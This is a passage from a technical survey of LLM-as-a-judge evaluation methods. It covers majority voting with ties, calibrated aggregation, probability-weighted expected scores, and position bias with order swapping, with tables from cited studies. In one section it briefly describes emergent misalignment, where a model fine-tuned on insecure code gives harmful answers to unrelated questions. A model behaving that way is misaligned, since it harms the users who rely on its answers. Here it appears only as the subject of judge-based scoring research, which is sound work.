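Many pairwise prompts allow ties, and more votes can then make the result worse. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) studied judges that write a chain of thought and then choose A, B or a tie. They swapped the order of the answers for half of the samples. Some of their pairs came from RewardBench 2, where they counted two correct or two incorrect answers as a true tie. Others were translations that several people had compared. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the correct label on four of the eight tasks, first with a majority vote and then with the paper's calibrated method.

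| Task | Vote of 4 | Vote of 12 | Calibrated, 4 samples | Calibrated, 12 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 65.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Chinese–English translation | 51.5% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% |

On all six RewardBench 2 tasks, a majority vote over 12 samples was slightly less accurate than one over 4. Adding samples brings the result closer to the judge's most likely verdict, and on these tasks that verdict was too rarely a tie. In the factual accuracy set, 53% of the pairs were true ties, but the majority vote was a tie on only about 6% of pairs. More samples helped on the two translation tasks, where fewer pairs were true ties.

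A majority vote also ignores the margin, so five votes to four counts the same as nine to nothing. The calibrated method uses all three vote counts. If A gets a votes, B gets b and "tie" gets c, with a + b + c = k, the method first computes

s = ½ log((a + 1)/(b + 1)) and t = log((c + 1)/(k + 1)).

The first number measures how far the votes lean toward A, and the second rises with the share of tie votes. The method then gives the three possible labels probabilities in these proportions:

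A better : tie : B better = exp(βs) : exp(η + γt) : exp(−βs)

The method estimates β, η and γ from a small set of items with known labels, usually 50 to 100. These values reflect how reliable a lead in votes is for this judge on this task, and how common true ties are. The method then picks the label with the smallest expected error, where confusing a win with a tie counts as an error of 1 and naming the wrong winner counts as an error of 2.

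Suppose β is 1.2 and the middle term is 1.8. A vote of five to four for A then gives probabilities of 29% for A, 47% for a tie and 24% for B, so the method returns a tie. A vote of nine to zero for A gives 66%, 30% and 4%, so the method returns A.

The comparison with majority voting is a little unfair, because the calibrated method learns from labeled examples and voting uses none. On factual accuracy, calling every pair a tie would be right 53.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the calibrated method with four samples, so much of the method's advantage on that task may come from learning that ties are common. On mathematics and safety, it does much better than always calling a tie, which would be right about half of the time. The calibrated method's accuracy levels off at around 12 samples on most tasks, so it can use more samples than a simple vote can.

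Very low temperatures made the calibrated method less accurate on most RewardBench 2 tasks. Dadkhahi and colleagues explain that the samples then become nearly identical, so twelve of them carry little more information than one.

### How many samples are enough?

The number of samples needed depends on whether the aim is a repeatable verdict or a correct one. Yagubyan measured repeatability by having two judges compare the answers to 29 questions 50 times each. The average flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's majority verdict on the same question, was 13.6%. Yagubyan then drew smaller sets of verdicts at random and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. It took 3 verdicts to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%.

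These averages combine very different questions. On the 14 questions with flip rates below 10%, one vote was enough for 90% and three for 95%. On the other 15, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. (The paper's abstract can be read as saying that 15 votes reach 95% on the difficult questions, but its detailed results give 15 as the number for 90%.)

This test compares verdicts with the judge's own 50-vote majority, not with the correct answers. A judge that always picked the wrong answer would match that majority after a single call. Eleven votes are therefore enough to make a verdict fairly repeatable, but the verdict could still be wrong.

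Some of the flips may also come from answer order rather than sampling noise, because Yagubyan showed the two answers in random order. The paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer written by GPT-4o-mini, so we cannot separate the two causes. Under either meaning of "A", mixing the orders cannot lower the flip rate, so the 13.6% is best read as an upper limit on these judges' sampling noise on closely matched answers. At a temperature of zero, one question still had a flip rate of 50%, as expected if order alone decided the verdict.

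Close cases need the most votes. Yagubyan suggests 5 to 10 calls for every comparison and 20 to 50 for the ambiguous ones. Lail and Markham tested a related method that used the spread of a cheap judge's scores to determine how many times GPT-5.4 scored each answer. With an average of at most two GPT-5.4 calls per answer, this reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the cost of scoring each answer once with GPT-5.4. Averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% at 1.2 times that cost. The 74.9% comes from only about 340 items and has a margin of error of 4.7 points, but the result gives no reason to prefer the more complicated method.

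An evaluator who wants correct verdicts needs some items with known answers. For yes-or-no decisions, Liu shows that two calls on each such item are enough to tell whether voting is sure to help. The evaluator counts the items on which both calls were right, exactly one was right, or both were wrong. A majority vote of three calls is certain to beat a single call if items with exactly one right call are more than twice as common as items with two wrong calls.

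Suppose that out of 100 items, both calls were right on 70, only one was right on 22, and both were wrong on 8. A single call is then right 81% of the time. Since 22 is more than twice 8, three votes must help, and by Liu's formulas their accuracy is between 82.7% and 89.0%. If the counts were instead 70, 12 and 18, a single call would be right 76% of the time and three votes anywhere from 73% to 81%, so voting might lower accuracy. These ranges treat the counts as exact, but counts from only 100 items are uncertain, and Liu gives a way to widen the ranges to allow for that.

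## Can an expected score be read from the judge's probabilities instead?

The evaluator can read an expected score from the judge's token probabilities if they are visible and the judge gives its score straight away. One call then gives the average that an unlimited number of samples would approach. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities remove only the randomness of the final score, and the evaluator still has to average over several chains of thought. In experiments, the expected score has helped mainly by breaking ties.

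### The formula and its origin

For a scale with possible scores s₁ to sₙ, the expected score is

E[S] = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

where p(sᵢ) is the probability that the judge gives the score sᵢ. Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 5 with these probabilities:

| Answer | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Mode | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4 | 4.2 |
| Y | 35% | 60% | 5% | 4 | 3.7 |

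Taking the most likely score gives both answers a 4. If one score is drawn for each answer, X scores higher 49.5% of the time, Y scores higher 9.5% of the time, and they tie 41% of the time. X's expected score is half a point higher than Y's, and computing the two expected scores takes one call per answer.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced this way of scoring for LLM judges in *G-EVAL*. They had noticed that one number, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, often dominated a judge's scores, and that models gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Both produce ties between answers of different quality.

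The G-Eval prompt contains the task, the criterion and a list of evaluation steps that a language model wrote in advance. The paper calls these steps a chain of thought, but they are the same for every text. The judge fills in a form with only a score and adds no reasoning of its own, so the score probabilities don't depend on a randomly sampled explanation.

GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues drew 20 scores per item at a temperature of 1 and used the frequency of each score as an estimate of its probability. If 12 of the 20 scores are 4s, the estimated probability of a 4 is 60%. The weighted sum is then the average of the 20 scores, so the GPT-4 version of G-Eval is a form of repeated sampling.

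On SummEval, the weighted scores raised GPT-4's average rank correlation with human ratings only from 0.502 to 0.514. GPT-3.5, whose probabilities were available, improved more, from 0.346 to 0.401. GPT-4's Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu, Iter and colleagues attribute the drop to their version of tau, which counts ties as neither agreement nor disagreement, so a judge that ties on difficult pairs avoids being marked wrong on them. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for GPT-4 is still mixed.

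### From token probabilities to a score

Probability-weighted scores are now common in research on emergent misalignment, which occurs when a model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) follows the usual procedure. GPT-4o rates each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and each rating is an average of the number tokens, weighted by the probabilities GPT-4o assigns to them.

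Using one call per rating saves a lot of money in this field. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) test each model on up to 3,202 prompts and collect ten responses to each prompt. Rating each model's responses for behavior and coherence takes up to about 64,000 calls per judge, and drawing 20 samples of each rating would take up to about 1.28 million.

The evaluator first has to find the token that contains the score. Domingues and colleagues tell the judge to answer with one token, so there is only one place to look. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*) search longer replies for a fixed phrase such as "Rating A:". If the phrase is missing, they use the last position where score tokens have more than half of the total probability. For open-weight judges that give no reasoning, they begin the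 reply with "Rating A:" themselves, so the next token is the score.

Several tokens can express the same verdict, for example "Yes" and "YES". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean yes and divides that sum by the total probability of all yes and no tokens. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the result is the expected score.

Dividing by the total is called renormalizing, and it matters for numerical scores too. Suppose the judge gives answer X a 3 with probability 8%, a 4 with 48% and a 5 with 24%, while the other 20% goes to words such as "The". The weighted sum is 3.36. Dividing it by 0.8 gives 4.2, the expected score when the judge gives a number. Without this step, an answer's score falls as the judge becomes more likely to start with a word.

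Renormalizing can also produce a score when the judge gives numbers very little probability. If a judge is about to refuse and the only number with any probability is "100", at 2%, the result is a perfect score. The code printed in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) therefore returns no score if the numbers have less than 25% of the probability in total. Domingues and colleagues apply the same cutoff to the combined probability of numbers and refusals, and record a refusal if it is more likely than all the numbers together.

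The first token's probabilities are not enough when a score can span several tokens. Some models store 10 as one token, while others split it into "1" and "0". Suppose a judge of the second kind has a 70% chance of starting its score with "1", 20% with "9" and 10% with "8", and always follows the "1" with a "0". Its expected score is 9.6, but a program that reads only the first token would report 3.3. The probability of a 10 is the probability of "1" times the probability of "0" after it. Computing every such product can take an extra call for each possible first digit. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids the problem because every score is a single digit.

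Some services return only part of the probability distribution. OpenAI returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, which is enough for a nine-point scale. But on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, when Wang, Zhang and Choi asked for a score from 1 to 99 without reasoning, the visible score tokens held only 88% of the probability on average. If the missing 12% belonged to scores that averaged 20 points lower than the visible ones, rescaling the visible probabilities to sum to 1 would make the expected score 2.4 points too high.

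When a service hides all the probabilities, or the judge always generates reasoning before its score, the evaluator can still sample scores, as G-Eval did with GPT-4.

### Sampling, and what reasoning changes

Lail and Markham describe the mean of several sampled scores as a Monte Carlo estimate of the expected score, or one based on random draws. For answer X, a single score has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the mean of 20 scores has a standard deviation of 0.13. Calculating the expected score from the probabilities gives 4.2 with no sampling noise, though rounding on the server can cause small differences.

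The two methods agree only if the samples are drawn from those same probabilities, which usually means sampling at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, samples would average about 4.17 for X and 3.75 for Y, so the gap would shrink from 0.50 to 0.42.

When the judge reasons first, its score S also depends on the random reasoning R. The law of total variance expresses the split between these two sources of noise, described earlier, as a formula:

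Var(S) = E[Var(S | R)] + Var(E[S | R])

E[Var(S | R)] is the average variance of the score within a chain of thought, and Var(E[S | R]) is the variance of the expected score between chains. Reading the probabilities after one chain of thought replaces the sampled score with E[S | R], which removes the variance within chains but not the variance between them.

In the earlier example of a judge that mentioned a factual error in 40% of its chains of thought, the score variance was 0.25 within chains and 2.16 between them. Reading the probabilities after one chain lowers the standard deviation only from 1.55 to 1.47. The judge's overall expected score is 6.8, but a single reading gives about 5 if the judge mentions the error in that chain and about 8 if it doesn't.

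Averaging over m independent chains divides the remaining variance by m. In this example, reading the probabilities after each of nine chains is about as precise as sampling one score after each of ten. The saving is larger when the reasoning hardly affects the score. If the variance between chains were only 0.05, one reading would be as precise as six sampled scores.

Greedy decoding makes the reading repeatable, but it still reflects only one chain of thought.

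### Does the mean beat the mode?

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the expected score with the most likely score for four judges on RewardBench and on MT-Bench pairs with unanimous human verdicts. Each judge scored each answer alone, scored both in one prompt, or picked the better one. It did each task with and without writing a short explanation first. Choosing the correct winner earned one point, and a tie earned half a point. Across the four judges, three tasks, two prompt styles and five test sets, the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

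The 40 pointwise cases are the cleanest comparison, because in the other 80 the mean and the mode also differed in whether they combined the results from the two answer orders before or after taking a verdict. The mean did better than the mode in 19 of the 20 pointwise cases without reasoning and 14 of the 20 with it. The table shows pointwise accuracy on RewardBench, where scores ran from 1 to 9.

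| Judge | Mode, score only | Mean, score only | Mode, reasoning first | Mean, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

Nearly all of the gain for GPT-4o and Llama comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean was right on 72% of those. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking these ties adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50) = 3.7 percentage points of the 4.0-point gain. Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean was right on 69% of those, which adds 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50) = 6.7 of the 7.1 points. On pairs where the most likely scores differed, the mean was at most 0.2 points more accurate.

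Using a finer scale to avoid ties did not help the mode here. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 99 without reasoning, its most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, and the mode's accuracy fell to 81.7%. A bias toward round numbers probably explains the ties in part. In a related test with reasoning, GPT-4o gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 3.6%, compared with 0.2% for each number next to one. On the finer scale, the mean's accuracy fell to 86.7% for GPT-4o and stayed at 79.3% for Llama.

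Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried a risk-averse score, which subtracts a measure of how far the distribution extends below its mean. It was slightly more accurate than the plain mean, at 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama.

Reasoning made the score distributions much narrower. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039 when scores were converted to a 0-to-1 scale, or from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale. Taking the mean then helps less, because most of the probability is already on one score.

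The score distribution after one chain of thought measures only the variance within that chain, so even if it is narrow, another chain might lead to a different score. Wang, Zhang and Choi used one greedy chain per judgment. They found that a single short explanation often made the judges worse, especially the smaller ones, but they did not test whether reasoning would still hurt if the evaluator averaged over many chains.

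The effect also depends on the task. When the judge picked the better of two answers, the smaller judges generally did better with reasoning. GPT-4o did best on RewardBench when it picked between two answers without reasoning (90.5% with the mean), while the three smaller judges did best with pointwise scores.

### Using expected scores to reduce contradictions

A judge can contradict itself by giving answer A a higher score than B and then preferring B in a direct comparison. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *TrustJudge* that whole-number scores cause many of these conflicts because they discard information. They prove that two different score distributions can have the same most likely score but different means, as X and Y do above. The mean also discards information, since a judge that puts all its probability on 4 has the same expected score as one that splits it evenly between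 3 and 5.

TrustJudge has the judge give a score out of 100, computes the expected score from renormalized probabilities, and converts it to the original five-point scale. The table shows how often scores and direct comparisons conflicted, including cases where one gave a tie and the other a winner.

| Judge | Single score, 1 to 5 | G-Eval-style score | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
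| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

Most of the improvement comes from using a weighted score at all. For Llama-3.1-70B, the G-Eval-style score accounts for 7.6 of the 8.4 points. TrustJudge's advantage over that score ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 points.

The scores became more consistent but not much more accurate. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer than the plain score to the human-checked reference in 52% of cases for Llama-3.1-70B and 50% for GPT-4o, but only 45% for the smallest Llama.

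The formula printed in the paper is also easy to misapply. It takes exponentials of the probabilities, which would weight the five scores far too evenly and give answer X an expected score of about 3.2 instead of 4.2. The accompanying text refers to logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities, and with logits the formula is ordinary renormalization.

TrustJudge's prompts ask for an explanation before the score, so each result still depends on one sampled chain of thought. This may partly explain why a reasoning model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, did so badly. It had conflicts on 58.75% of pairs with plain scores and 49.28% with TrustJudge, about twice the rates of the ordinary Llama. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest instead that training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge.

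### Are the probabilities right?

A judge's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, answer A should be better in 70% of the pairs where the judge gives it a 70% chance of being better. Reading the probabilities accurately doesn't ensure calibration, because a judge can be confidently wrong.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this by turning each pair of score distributions into a forecast between 0 and 1. Their formula gives X about a 66% chance of being better than Y. They measured error as the squared difference between the forecast and the human label, so lower is better. A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25 on RewardBench. Without reasoning, using the mean instead of the mode lowered the error from 0.118 to 0.102 for GPT-4o and from 0.192 to 0.155 for Llama-3.1-8B. The forecasts are therefore better than all-or-nothing verdicts. But squared error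 also falls when a judge gets more pairs right, so these figures don't show that forecasts of 70% are right 70% of the time.

A wide score distribution is also only a weak sign that people would disagree. On MT-Bench, the spread of GPT-4o's pointwise scores had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the spread of human verdicts. On another dataset, the correlation was 0.36 for correctness ratings and about zero for verbosity ratings.

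Judges also use the same scale differently. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of responses either a 0 or a 10, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 39%. The average score was 3.23 from GPT-4.1-mini and 4.37 from Claude. The gap between models trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code was 0.54 points with GPT-4.1-mini and 1.04 with Claude. Computing each judge's expected score more precisely would not make the two agree.

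These differences matter more when a study applies a cutoff. Saxena counts a coherent response as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30, while *Inoculation Prompting* uses a cutoff of 50. Suppose a judge gives a response a 20 with probability 60% and a 60 with probability 40%. The mode is 20, which is below both cutoffs. The expected score is 36, which the judge would never give, and it counts as misaligned under the cutoff of 50 but not under the cutoff of 30.

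Calibration aside, if the judge's probabilities are biased, the expected score will be too. For example, G-Eval's weighted GPT-4 scores were higher on average for summaries by GPT-3.5 than for summaries by professional writers, even among pairs where human judges preferred the writer's version. But the human preferences were unreliable (Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was only 0.07), so Liu, Iter and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

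## What does judging both orders correct, and what does it leave?

Judging a pair in both orders and averaging the results removes any fixed bonus the judge gives to whichever answer comes first. It doesn't remove biases that depend on the answers themselves, such as a preference for longer ones. If the judge picks the same slot nearly every time, the averaged results are also almost no help in comparing the answers' quality.

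### Why a constant bonus cancels

Let g be the expected gap between the judge's scores, A minus B, apart from any effect of order. It includes the true difference in quality and any systematic bias. If the first slot adds b points to an answer, the expected gap is g + b when A comes first and g − b when B does. The average of the two is

½[(g + b) + (g − b)] = g,

so b drops out whatever its size or sign. If an evaluator makes m calls with A first and n calls with B first, the average gap is

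g + b × (m − n)/(m + n).

The second term is zero when m equals n. When every call has A first, it equals b, no matter how many calls there are. Splitting the calls evenly doesn't make the average noisier, since the noise depends only on the total number of calls. An even split also lets us measure the position effect, because half the difference between the scores in the two orders is b.

In the worked example from the first section, g is +0.5 (−1 for quality plus 1.5 for length) and b is 1. Eight calls with A first give an average gap of +1.5, while four calls in each order give +0.5. The typical error falls from 2.52 points to 1.54. But the correct gap is −1, and the average over both orders still favors A about 92% of the time, because A is longer in both. Without the length bias, the same eight calls would give an expected gap of −1.

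For verdicts, the position effect cancels in the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, the log-odds of choosing A over B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when B does. Adding the two and dividing by 4 gives the preference θ, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 4 gives the position effect β. *DIAL* (2026) notes that Davidson and Beaver had already added order effects to a statistical model of paired comparisons in 1977.

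Averaging the probabilities themselves is less exact. Suppose θ is 0.2, β is 1 and the judge can't call a tie. The judge then chooses A 92% of the time when A comes first and 17% of the time when B does, for an average of 54%. Without the position effect, it would choose A 60% of the time, so the average still favors A but understates the judge's preference for it.

Sampling noise also causes some of the flips after a swap. If the judge picks A with probability p₁ when A comes first and p₂ when B does, two calls in opposite orders disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Two calls in the same order disagree, on average over the two orders, with probability p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂). The difference, (p₁ − p₂)², is the disagreement due to order. With probabilities of 90% and 50%, half of the swapped pairs of calls disagree, but 34% would have disagreed without a swap, so order adds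 16 percentage points.

### When the bonus does not cancel

The first slot may help one answer more than the other. If it adds b₁ points to A and b₂ points to B, the average over both orders is

g + (b₁ − b₂)/2.

If the favored position adds 1 point to A's score but 0.4 to B's, averaging the scores from both orders leaves a bias of 0.3 points in A's favor. As with any other systematic bias, taking more samples doesn't remove it.

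A limited scale alone can make the bonuses unequal. Suppose a judge would score A 10 and B 9 out of 10 without position bias, but adds a point to whichever answer comes first. A can't score above 10, so the gap is 1 when A comes first and 0 when B does. Averaging the two orders gives a gap of 0.5, half the correct gap, although A still wins.

It is hard to tell from verdicts alone how unequal the bonuses are in practice. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, and *DIAL* adds that it varies across judges and tasks. But a constant bonus would also flip verdicts most often on close pairs, because a bonus of 1 point changes the winner only when g lies between −1 and 1. Distinguishing unequal bonuses from a constant one takes scores or probabilities.

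Zhang and colleagues leave length out of their model but suggest adding it later as a feature whose sign flips when the order changes. Such a feature can only describe a position effect that depends on length. A plain preference for length has the same sign in both orders, because if A is longer than B, it is longer in either position. That preference therefore ends up in θ.

Finally, a judge that always picks the first answer gives A and B one win each, so the combined result is unbiased but provides no information about quality. In the log-odds model, this happens when β is very large. If θ is 0.2 and β is 5, the judge picks A 99.997% of the time when A comes first and 0.007% of the time when B does. The average is 50.002%, which is too close to 50% for any realistic number of sampled verdicts to reveal the preference for A.

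### Early judges

Some early judges came close to this extreme. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and GPT-4 compare answers from the open model Vicuna-13B with those of two other models on 80 questions:

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate, shown first | Vicuna's win rate, shown second | Conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
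| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |

ChatGPT favored the second answer and GPT-4 the first, even though the prompt told them not to let the order affect their judgment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still recommends such an instruction along with order swapping, but these results give little reason to rely on the instruction.

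In a harder test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same result in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favored whichever answer came first on 75.0% of pairs and never favored whichever came second. But when they renamed the assistants in the prompt, it favored the first on only 11.2% and the second on 28.7%. Much of its apparent position effect was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Swapping the answers cancels both effects if the names stay with the positions, but the name preference remains if the names move with the answers.

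Adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

Wang, Li and colleagues also measured accuracy on the 80 comparisons of Vicuna and ChatGPT. Three of the researchers labeled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. In the repeated-sampling tests, the judge scored both answers at a temperature of 1, and the answer with the higher average score won. For the methods that used one order, the team chose that order at random and averaged the results of 100 runs.

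| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before explanation, one call | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Explanation before scores, one call | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Explanation first, three samples in one order | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Explanation first, six samples in one order | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Explanation first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% |

The last two methods both use six calls. Using both orders raised accuracy by 1.6 points with GPT-4 and 3.1 with ChatGPT, but on 80 questions that is a difference of only one to three questions, so the experiment alone can't establish that using both orders is better. The algebra is the stronger argument, since splitting the same six calls between the orders requires no extra calls.

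The test was also demanding for order swapping because the single order was random, so neither model had a consistent advantage across the questions. An evaluator who always put the same model first could have got much more misleading results.

### More recent judges

Zhang and colleagues tested three newer judges. Each judge compared pairs of SummEval summaries in both orders at a temperature of zero and replied with a single letter to choose the first summary, the second, or a tie. The table shows the number of pairs where the order affected the result. A negative β means the judge favors the second slot.

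| Judge | Pairs affected by order | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Other changes | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | −0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −2.35 |

The paper reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second slot in 87% of affected pairs and DeepSeek in 48%. These percentages can hide differences between judges because they leave out the unaffected pairs. If the full set contains 1,000 pairs, as it appears to, Claude chose the second slot in both orders on 79% of all pairs and DeepSeek on 7%.

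A β of −2.35 means that moving an answer into the second slot multiplies its odds of winning by about 110. The factor is 3.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 for DeepSeek, whose estimate is compatible with no effect. The larger figures may be too low, because the method's estimate was 1.40 in a simulation with a true β of 2.0.

With this prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts in the two orders agreed on fewer than one pair in ten, so comparing them would give an evaluator very little information. The prompt allowed no reasoning, so the result may not apply to prompts that ask for an explanation first.

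### Four ways to handle a conflict

When the two orders disagree, an evaluator can average the scores, call the pair a tie or drop it. Another option is to run only one order, chosen at random for each pair, which takes half as many judge calls. The table shows the results of all four rules on the worked example, ignoring sampling noise. The gaps in the two orders are +1.5 and −0.5 with the length bias, and 0 and −2 without it.

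| Rule | Calls per pair | With length bias | Without length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | 2 | A wins by 0.5 | B wins by 1 |
| Call a conflict a tie | 2 | Tie | Tie |
| Drop conflicts | 2 | No result | No result |
| Choose one order at random | 1 | A or B, equally likely | Tie or B, equally likely |

Averaging selects the worse answer while the length bias remains, but it is the only rule that reliably selects the better answer once the bias is removed.

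Zheng and colleagues used the tie rule in their experiments: an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any other result is a tie. The rule is cautious, but it makes the lead needed to win depend on the judge's position effect. If the judge adds a constant bonus to the answer in one position, an answer wins only if its lead without the bonus is larger than the bonus. A judge with a 2-point bonus would call many more ties than one with a 0.2-point bonus, even if the two were otherwise equally good at rating answers. In the worked example, the tie rule avoids the wrong verdict only because the position effect is larger than A's 0.5-point lead, and without that effect A would win in both orders.

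The rules also produce different win rates. Suppose that on 100 questions, system A wins in both orders on 40 and system B on 20, while the answer shown first wins both times on the other 40. If each of these conflicts counts as a tie, worth half a win, A's win rate is 60%. Dropping the conflicts raises it to 67%, because A won 40 of the remaining 60 questions. Averaging the scores could give anything from 40% to 80%, depending on which system has the higher average on each conflicting question.

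Dropping conflicts, where the verdict changes with the order, removes mostly close comparisons and exaggerates the stronger system's lead. It can also discard most of the data. In Wang, Li and colleagues' comparison of Vicuna and ChatGPT, it would remove 66 of the 80 questions with ChatGPT as judge and 37 with GPT-4. Conflicts are more useful as a warning, and Wang, Li and colleagues used the mix of verdicts across both orders to choose pairs for human review.

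Choosing one order at random gives the same 60% win rate on average as the tie rule, with half the calls, but it adds a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points in this example. Each verdict still contains the full position effect, so the method is better suited to comparing systems overall than to making decisions about particular answers. Zheng and colleagues call random ordering a more aggressive approach that can work at large scale.

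For overall comparisons, it can even be the better use of a fixed budget. Suppose an evaluator can afford 2N calls, and g varies across questions with variance τ². The average gap has these variances under the two designs:

N questions in both orders: (2τ² + σ²)/2N

2N questions in one random order: (τ² + b² + σ²)/2N

Here σ² is the sampling noise in one call. The random design is more precise when τ is larger than b, meaning that the gap varies between questions by more than the position bonus. This assumes that the evaluator has enough questions and that b is about the same for all of them.

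Randomization is also practical when a judge ranks many answers at once. Five answers have 120 possible orders, too many to try on every question. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a judge ranked answers from five models, and the researchers randomized the order for every call. Across 15,000 rankings, an answer's chance of being ranked first varied from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position in the list, compared with 20% if position had no effect.

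### Combining the orders before or after a verdict

Averaging can also work without numerical scores if the judge's probabilities are available. Suppose a judge prefers A with probability 95% when A comes first, and B with probability 70% when B comes first. Taking one verdict from each order produces a tie, with one win each. Averaging A's probabilities in the two orders, 95% and 30%, gives 62.5%, so A wins.

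Wang, Zhang and Choi tested both approaches with a prompt that asked the judge to reason and then choose A, B or a tie. "Verdict first" takes the most likely choice in each order and then combines the two. "Combine first" averages the probabilities from the two orders and then takes the most likely choice. A tie earned half a point.

| Judge | RewardBench, verdict first | RewardBench, combine first | MT-Bench, verdict first | MT-Bench, combine first |
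|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 73.1% | 57.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 88.4% | 86.1% | 86.5% |

Combining the two orders first made Llama 16 to 21 percentage points more accurate but barely changed GPT-4o. Combining first matters only when the two orders disagree, and settling a direct conflict correctly gains half a point on that pair. Llama's gain on RewardBench therefore implies that its verdicts conflicted on roughly a third of the pairs or more. On these pairs, the less certain of its two verdicts was often the wrong one.

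When Wang, Zhang and Choi used the mean of each distribution instead of its most likely choice, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 73.2% whether they combined the two orders before or after taking the mean. The mean keeps the strength of the preference in each order, so combining later loses nothing. If the probabilities are hidden, an evaluator can get a similar result by sampling several verdicts in each order and pooling all the votes.

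Combining the two orders first increases the error if the result is still a plain verdict. For Llama on RewardBench, the squared error of the most likely choice rose from 0.240 to 0.265, because a wrong winner counts as a larger error than a tie. The mean had lower errors, 0.207 and 0.222. An evaluator who needs to know how certain a result is should keep the combined probability instead of reducing it to a winner.

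*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends asking for a detailed rationale to reduce position bias, but Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning could make disagreements between the two orders more extreme. With the same three choices on RewardBench, the average absolute difference between GPT-4o's preferences in the two orders was about the same with reasoning (0.085) as without (0.089). However, the average squared difference, which gives more weight to large disagreements, was higher with reasoning (0.078) than without (0.035). Reasoning narrows the judge's distribution, as described earlier, so when its preferences differed between orders, they were often completely opposed.

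### The order of options in a rubric

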